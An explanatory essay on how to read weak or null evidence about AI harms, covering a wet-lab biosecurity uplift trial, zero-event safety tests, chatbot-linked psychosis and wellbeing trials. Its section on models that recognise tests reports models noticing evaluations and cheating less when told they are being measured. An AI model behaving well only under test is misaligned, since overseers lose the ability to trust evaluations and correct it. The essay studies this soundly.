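For biosecurity, the ratio is probably the better measure, because the number of people who can do something dangerous grows in proportion to it. If 1,000 beginners attempted these tasks, about 66 would succeed without AI, and the data are consistent with up to 135 succeeding with it. Their success would not mean that all of them could make a weapon, because the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and performed the tasks separately instead of completing one project from beginning to end.

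Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift on a task was "likely modest". This is a reasonable best guess, but it relies on the pooled model, under which there is about a one in seven chance that AI does not help at all. Active Site's summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift. This range seems to come from the pooled model, but it appears directly after the completion rates of 5% and 7%, so a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty in that comparison. The interval for the comparison itself is much wider.

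Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, argued in a post for METR that the result was still "very informative", partly because it contradicted what most experts expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts collected before the results were known. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded, or about 5%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 13%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the forecast and the result. The trial could therefore refute that forecast despite its low power.

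Righetti's other reason is that the trial established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, people will have a baseline to compare it with.

### Where participants went wrong

People disagreed about the cause of the null result. Some took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience and that a chatbot cannot put into words. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) investigated the cause by examining participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The analysis was a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND.

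They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did slightly worse. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, and a model with enough information should be able to help with that choice. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and, according to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, almost four-fifths of the people who chose correctly then failed in the lab work, which looks like a lack of practical skill.

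The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and that 29 of those also used a suitable method. Without both, participants could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. Of the 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

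The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who chose badly might also have made mistakes at the bench. The counts also cover only people who had AI, so they show where those participants failed but not how much AI helped or hurt them. The counts still weaken the argument that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. The transcripts contained frequent wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

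### Novices at a computer

A study published in the same month as the trial found a very large benefit from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

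The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. This is still a big effect, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets of problems. In the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the scientific paper containing the key information, and the AI group scored slightly lower. Experts had attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

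The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten of the participants answered most of the written questions, switching between using AI and not using it, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few people found some of the questions online. These weaknesses could have inflated the estimate somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models don't explain the different results. On the odds ratio scale, the laboratory trial's interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.0, which barely overlaps with the interval from Zhang and colleagues. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A novice who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets full marks on a written problem, and in the computer-based study the models working alone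 often scored higher than the novices using them. In a laboratory, the novice has to recognise good advice, act on it for weeks and avoid ruining the experiment. The laboratory trial's null result is therefore no evidence that AI gives novices little useful knowledge, but the computer-based study did not test whether they can use that knowledge at the bench.

### How long the result stays valid

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies in which people planned biological attacks on paper, with and without AI. Neither found a significant benefit from AI. Both tested models from 2023 and are now of historical interest only. The laboratory trial is becoming outdated in the same way. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants could use new releases from the three companies, but GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended, and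 Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Active Site calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

The internet group's success rate should change slowly, as long as researchers can still keep AI out of the comparison group. The limit on uplift is likely to go out of date sooner, because models improve and people learn to use them better. Results that show a benefit tend to stay valid longer than such limits. If mid-2025 models helped novices solve biology problems, later ones probably do too, unless companies have deliberately blocked them.

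How long the limit holds depends on why the models failed to help. If the obstacle was practical skill, better written advice would change little and the null result could hold for years. If it was bad advice, the result became less reliable as the advice improved, and the transcript analysis suggests that this has already happened for at least one task. The number of new models since the trial is only a rough guide to how outdated the result is. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November flagship as highly capable in biology, but reports mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. A more direct check is to ask a new model the questions on which participants went wrong. This would cost much less than another trial, although it cannot show whether a novice would ask the right question or follow the answer.

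Righetti proposes running new trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though he expects later ones to be faster. He adds that this makes sense only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. If anyone can download the model, it is too late to find uplift in a trial six months later.

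Repeating the trial at its original size would not be enough. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed again after the results expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected, so these figures may be too low. If the forecasts are right, and the internet group stays at 6.6%, a trial with 77 people in each group would have at best about a one in four chance of detecting even the 2030 effect. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 700 people in each group. With smaller trials, researchers could report "no significant effect" year after year while the uplift slowly grew.

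## Rare harms and tests that record no cases

In the laboratory trial, only about one beginner in fifteen completed the core tasks without AI, so the researchers had very few successes to compare. Many of the harms people fear from AI are hundreds of times rarer than that. A study of such a harm may record no cases at all, which sounds even more reassuring than "no significant effect". How much it should reassure readers depends mainly on how many people or trials the researchers observed.

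### The rule of three

Suppose a harm strikes each person independently with probability p. The chance that one person escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n people in a study escape it is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, researchers reject any value of p that would produce a study with no cases less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

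Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with a complication rate of zero. They stated the rule for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a death can exclude only death rates above 6%.

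If a safety test finds no harmful results in 520 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/520, or just under 0.6%. To exclude a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 observations with no cases. More than a billion people now use AI, so a harm at that rate would affect more than 100,000 of them, yet a test with 520 trials would record no cases about 95% of the time.

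Thirty thousand observations are enough only if no case turns up. With one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and researchers need about 47,000 observations to exclude the same rate. The rule gives a one-sided bound. With no cases, the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is closer to 3.7/n.

People sometimes treat the upper bound 3/n as an estimate of the risk. Suppose an older model gave 2 harmful answers in 1,000 trials and a newer one gave none in 520. Comparing the older model's observed rate of 0.2% with the newer one's upper bound of 0.58% makes the newer model look almost three times as dangerous, even though it gave no harmful answers. A like-for-like comparison would use the older model's upper bound, which is 0.63%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because it leads decision makers to mix methods in this way, and because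 the pessimism compounds when they combine several bounds. Multiplying the upper bounds for two independent safeguards, for example, gives a figure far more pessimistic than "95%" suggests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends putting everything already known about the risk into a prior belief. The bound is useful for saying what a study has excluded, but it is a poor input for calculating expected harm.

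### Harms that also happen without AI

The rule of three works when a single case would be enough to show harm. Suicide and psychosis also happen without chatbots, so researchers have to look for an increase over the base rate, which requires studying far more people.

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots raised the rate among their users by 20%, it would be 16.8 per 100,000. The average of the two rates is 15.4 per 100,000 and the difference is 2.8 per 100,000, so the rule of 16 gives

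n ≈ 16 × 0.000154/0.000028² ≈ 3.1 million

people in each group, followed for a year. The researchers would expect about 430 deaths among those who did not use chatbots and 520 among those who did. With 100,000 people in each group, they would expect 14 deaths and 17, and the study could reliably detect only an increase to more than double the base rate. Among 100 million users, the 20% rise that it would almost certainly miss means 2,800 additional deaths a year.

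Psychotic disorders are also rare, with a few dozen new cases per 100,000 people a year, so they are hard to study for much the same reason. A trial that gives a chatbot to a thousand people and measures their average wellbeing provides no useful evidence about suicide or psychosis. One suicide would be expected every seven years in a group of that size.

Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by studying people at higher risk. If the base rate were ten times as high, they would need about 310,000 people in each group. They can also follow fewer people for longer, but chatbots change during that time, and an effect averaged over five years may not apply to any chatbot still in use.

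### What case reports can establish

Since experiments of this size are impractical, much of the evidence on severe mental-health events comes from case reports, which can include details that no survey would capture. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from his conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The excerpts are direct evidence that a chatbot can respond this way to someone who is seriously ill. They cannot show whether he would have been equally ill without it, and the report's title describes the psychosis as substance-induced.

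*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome in press reports of psychiatric harm associated with chatbots. In at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide, relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. The review advises caution about the patterns of dependence in these reports because they come from journalists' and families' interpretations, not validated measures.

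Many people would die by suicide after using a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at the American rate, there would be about 112,000 such deaths a year, or more than 2,000 a week. The world rate is lower, but the total would still be in the tens of thousands a year. Chatbot use before a suicide is therefore almost no evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. A transcript in which the chatbot encourages self-harm is much more informative about that case.

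Doctors identified thalidomide as a cause of birth defects from a modest number of cases, because the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare. Psychosis after heavy chatbot use has no similarly distinctive feature. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis, and concludes that the existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish causation.

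The number of published cases doesn't show how common a harm is either. Newspapers select dramatic stories, and many patients never tell anyone what they discussed with a chatbot, so the count could be too high or too low. Some listed cases may also not be reports of individual patients. In the case table of *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Case 21 is an expert letter about people at risk of psychosis in general, and Case 22 is a review of other literature.

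### Company data and hospital records

Companies can observe far more people than any clinic can. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI called the figures rough and said the categories overlap.

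These figures show that a great many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the distress. There is no comparison group, and people may well turn to a chatbot because they already feel suicidal. Small detection errors can also greatly distort rates this low. If 0.05% of users truly had symptoms, a detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would report 0.15%, three times the true share.

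OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reported that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Fewer bad answers should help, but nobody can convert that percentage into a number of psychotic episodes or deaths prevented. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that the failure rates on the company's tests do not represent average use either, because the company built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly.

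Hospital records cover fewer people but contain clinical diagnoses. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, drew on the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes of those with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the matches. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in unremarkable ways, such as looking for recipes.

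Chance variation in a count of 28 gives a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 40 patients, or 0.009% to 0.019%. The larger uncertainty is how many cases the notes missed. The count includes only patients whose clinicians learned about the chatbot and wrote it down, and Bergson and colleagues list this ascertainment bias first among their limitations. The denominator also includes everyone who received mental health care, whether or not they had psychosis or had used a chatbot. The share among chatbot users with psychosis must be higher, but the study cannot show by how much.

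Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI's figure is more than five times theirs and measures something different. Theirs is based on clinical judgements recorded among patients over more than three years, and OpenAI's on possible signs in the conversations of all users during one week. Neither figure supports the other as an estimate of how often chatbots cause psychosis.

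The more useful finding is that 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. This difference was statistically significant and suggests that people in the early stages of illness may be especially vulnerable. But clinicians may also question new patients more thoroughly about recent behaviour, which would explain part of the difference. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 patients, and they put only 3 in the category for new symptoms in previously healthy people.

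The paper also contains an inconclusive null result. It reports no significant difference in clinical history between the groups, but 18% of the 28 patients with chatbot-related psychosis had previously attempted suicide, compared with 41% of the 17 ordinary users. With groups this small, even a gap that wide can fail to reach statistical significance.

### Starting from the cases

A case-control study does not need millions of participants. Researchers start with people who have had the outcome (the cases), choose similar people who have not (the controls), and compare how many in each group had used chatbots heavily beforehand. Suppose that 30% of the controls had been heavy users. If heavy use raised the risk of a rare outcome by 20%, about 34% of the cases would have been heavy users. By the rule of 16, the study would then need about 2,200 cases and 2,200 controls, instead of 3 million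 people in each group.

A case-control study can examine a rare harm with fewer participants, but the comparison is easy to bias. Investigators may search the phone of someone who has died and find months of chatbot conversations, while the controls only answer a questionnaire. Chatbot use would then look more common among the cases even if it had no effect. Controls recruited from an online panel would probably use chatbots more than the general population, which would bias the result in the other direction and could produce a false null.

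It is harder to establish whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so the illness can cause the chatbot use. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, used a survey that measured both at once, which can establish an association between psychosis risk and AI use but not their order. Dated chat logs would help because researchers could compare people's use before their first symptoms. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include such logs, and for clinicians to ask about AI use routinely. Asking every psychiatric patient the same questions would also reduce ascertainment bias in future record searches.

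### What a clean safety test is worth

Developers can run safety tests much faster than anyone can count psychiatric cases. They send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the mathematics of zero cases to these tests. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, so a test with no harmful answers puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful answers.

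Kaur then asked how much the clean result should shift someone's belief between a model with an unacceptable rate of harmful answers and a model with half that rate. This shift is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first model divided by its probability under the second.

If the worse model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the better one on 0.05%, the worse model would pass all 520 prompts with probability 0.999^520, or 59%, and the better one with probability 0.9995^520, or 77%, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the tested model was equally likely to be either one should, after a clean result, put the chance that it is the worse one at 44%. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and that chance falls from 50% to about 7%.

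The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate, as Kaur's figures show:

| Unacceptable rate of harmful answers | To exclude that rate (95%) | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These odds compare the unacceptable rate with half that rate. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the odds fall at least tenfold only when the unacceptable rate is above about 0.9%. The size of the drop also depends on the rate chosen for comparison. If the better model never gave harmful answers, such a result would multiply the odds for an unacceptable rate of 0.1% by 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

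Kaur concludes that a clean result on a test of ordinary size is strong evidence about fairly common kinds of harmful answer, and that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless are wrong. Kaur also concludes that no affordable test of this type can provide such evidence about very rare kinds, and that developers should rely on something else instead of enlarging the benchmark. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 70,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below that line, because nobody has good measurements of the rates.

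Kaur also calculates the rate at which a clean result carries as much evidence as one harmful answer. For 520 prompts that rate is 0.133%, and at higher rates the clean result carries more. A clean result at 0.133% is not strong evidence, however, since it multiplies the odds by only about 0.7. Above about 0.27%, a single harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the better model, because the worse one would probably have given more. So the calculation does not mean that a clean benchmark outweighs a confirmed dangerous answer found elsewhere. As Kaur says, a reproduced harmful answer shows that the model can produce it, and a clean result is hardly evidence against that.

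Better tests can provide evidence that larger ones cannot. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. One such failure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a developer has to try the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur found that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds against them.

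### Repeated prompts and unrepresentative ones

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, correcting for clustering makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering for the published figure. For the same reason, 30,000 conversations with 300 people do not provide 30,000 independent observations of users.

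The unit of counting can also change partway through a report. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience. Trials are also easy to miscount when skilled testers adapt each question to the last answer, because a hundred questions in one campaign make up one trial.

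Even 100,000 independent prompts would bound the harm only for prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Ordinary queries are only part of what a model receives, and the test sets may be closer to the deliberate attacks they are meant to imitate. But a model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still respond badly to someone who slides into a delusion over weeks of conversation, because such a conversation is quite unlike a single harmful request.

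### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in almost every case that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

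A model can notice a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so noticing matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect in a task where models could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was measuring its behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a similar fivefold reduction applied to a rare harm, a bound of 0.57% under test would correspond to almost 3% in ordinary use.

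Adding more prompts does not solve the problem that a dangerous model might recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a model would do so and behave well throughout. The probability of a clean result from a dangerous model is then at least 20% however many prompts are used, so the likelihood ratio is at least 0.2. Even a million clean results would reduce the odds of danger at most fivefold, because the model might have produced them all after recognising the test once. Kaur makes a more general version of this argument and concludes that such behaviour would probably further limit what safety tests can show.

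Readers therefore need an estimate of how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour, and developers rarely give one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its own analysis, linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. The company published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

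Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering earlier models, argued that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, partly because the company's assessments had not found it. It lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though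 it made no redactions. If limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, the clean assessments will be much less reassuring about a more capable model.

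## Weak comparisons: partial use, mislabelled exposure and short follow-up

A study with thousands of participants and a common outcome can still miss a real harm if its groups barely differ in how much they use AI. In a trial that gives one group a chatbot, some people in that group never open it, and some in the comparison group use their own. The problem gets worse as AI spreads, because comparison groups that don't use it are harder to find.

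### Partial use

Suppose a chatbot raises its users' loneliness by an average amount d and affects nobody else. If 70% of the chatbot group and 40% of the comparison group use one, average loneliness rises by 0.7d in the first group and by 0.4d in the second. The researchers see only the difference, 0.3d. In general,

measured effect = u × d

where u is the share of users in the exposed group minus the share in the comparison group. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so dilution multiplies it by 1/u².

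Psychologists usually give effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores are spread. For an effect of d SD, the rule of 16 gives 16/d² people in each group. The table applies this to a harm of 0.2 SD among users, a size psychologists conventionally call small.

| Difference in use (u) | Measured effect | Sample multiplied by | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
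| 1 | 0.20 SD | 1 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 SD | 2 | about 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 SD | 4 | 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 SD | 11 | about 4,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 SD | 100 | 40,000 |

Raising u from 0.3 to 0.6 helps as much as recruiting four times as many people.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) had a diluted comparison group of this kind. For five weeks, 89 people talked to an AI model about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as they normally would. About 38% of the comparison group already used AI more than once a week. If any regular use could produce the effect, u was at most about 0.6. The team had planned for 64 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.5 SD. At u = 0.6, that effect would shrink to 0.3 SD, and detecting it would take about 180 people in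 each group. The study still found a large rise in attachment to AI, because dilution hides moderate effects much more easily than very large ones.

Dropping participants who ignored their instructions undoes the randomisation, because people who keep using a chatbot for weeks may be lonelier, or have more free time, than those who give up. Careful trials compare everyone as originally assigned, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) used this approach in a six-week trial of a wellbeing app at three American universities. Participants opened the app on 3.5 days a week on average, but use varied widely. Because the analysis included everyone, it measured the effect of being offered the app, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it.

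### Mislabelled exposure

Outside trials, researchers have to infer who uses AI from surveys, job titles or account records, and they mislabel some people. Sensitivity is the share of actual users who are labelled as users, and specificity is the share of actual non-users who are labelled as non-users.

Take a case-control study of heavy chatbot use. If a share p of the cases or of the controls really were heavy users, the measured share is

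sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the exposure measure has the same sensitivity and specificity in cases and controls, the measured gap in exposure between them equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the multiplier is 0.7. A true gap of 4 percentage points is then measured as 2.8, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it.

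When researchers instead compare the outcomes of labelled users and labelled non-users, the multiplier is again u, the actual share of users in the first group minus the actual share in the second. If half the population uses AI, the same error rates give a u of about 0.7. If only a tenth does, u falls to 0.45, because more than half of the people labelled as users don't use AI. A fairly accurate label can therefore work badly for a rare kind of use, such as romantic relationships with chatbots.

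Exposure labels can also go out of date during a study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 respondents had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the researchers recorded their use as zero. If they had kept the original label, about a quarter of the people counted as users would have been non-users.

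These formulas assume that errors are equally common among people who suffered the harm and people who didn't. If lonely people overstate their chatbot use, mislabelling can produce a false association.

### Harms that build up

A short follow-up also shrinks the measured effect. Suppose a harm grows steadily until it reaches its full size D after T weeks. After t weeks it has reached D × t/T. If a chatbot takes a year to weaken someone's friendships, a four-week trial can measure only a thirteenth of the damage, and would need 169 times as many people as a year-long trial to detect it. If u is also 0.3, the measured effect is 0.3 × 1/13, or about 2% of the eventual harm.

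Real effects can grow or fade with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder, then had about 2,000 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people reported growing sadness when a conversation ended, and it grew faster with the warm versions. A one-day experiment would have overstated the warm versions' appeal and understated the attachment.

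### Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

The best known trial of chatbots and wellbeing is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, with no group that went without a chatbot. The conditions combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

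The conditions also produced similar amounts of use. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with condition averages ranging from 4.4 minutes for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice. A comparison of groups less than two minutes apart is weak evidence about the effects of spending hours a day with a chatbot.

In the trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the mode and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may cause loneliness, or people who are becoming lonely may talk for longer.

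The randomised results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed between versions. In the first, people assigned to a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people assigned to a text one, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the voices led people to talk for longer. Adjusting for time therefore compares different sorts of people who happened to use the chatbot for equal times. The revised version reported no significant effects of the experimental conditions. Neither version can show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain this.

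Kirk and colleagues obtained a much more precise null. After a month, the emotional health of people assigned to warm and cold versions of a chatbot differed by 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This tightly bounds the difference between the two styles, but the result would be the same if both harmed people equally. The trial did find that people assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to politics (0.06 SD, interval 0.01 to 0.11). The team also compared daily users with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, but had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

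A difference in an AI's style can still matter. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that supported whatever they thought, and others with one that stayed neutral. The first group was less satisfied with their real social lives afterwards, by 0.20 SD, though the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The study leaves open whether the effect would grow or level off over months.

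Researchers have to compare use with non-use to learn whether chatbots do harm at all. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They monitored compliance closely, so u was probably high. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. With two groups of about 90, a simple comparison of final scores has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.4 SD. Adjusting for initial loneliness could roughly halve that. The null is therefore fair evidence against a large effect of ten minutes a day, but weak evidence against an effect of 0.1 SD.

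The strongest contrast came from a study that took AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group had complied fully. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in that group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

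| Trial | Randomised comparison | Length | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | 4 weeks | No significant effects in the revised version |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI | 4 weeks | Emotional health: no difference (−0.05 to 0.05 SD) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Supportive or neutral AI | 3 weeks | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower (about 0.04 to 0.36) |
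| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI (about 0.01 to 0.19) |

(The intervals in the third and fifth rows are rough reconstructions from p-values and sample sizes.)

The deactivation result is less secure than the study's design might suggest. The estimate's interval nearly includes zero, so the true effect may well be smaller. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, and uneven dropout can bias a comparison even after statistical adjustment. Everyone in the study had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded the users most attached to it.

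Zhao and colleagues also found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing, and they suggest that the effects may be concentrated in people's social lives. Their results don't establish this, because a significant result alongside a non-significant one does not show that the two effects differ. Two weeks after the break ended, the estimated gain in general wellbeing was 0.065 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.19. A gain as large as the fall in loneliness is well within that interval, so the null result on wellbeing is inconclusive.

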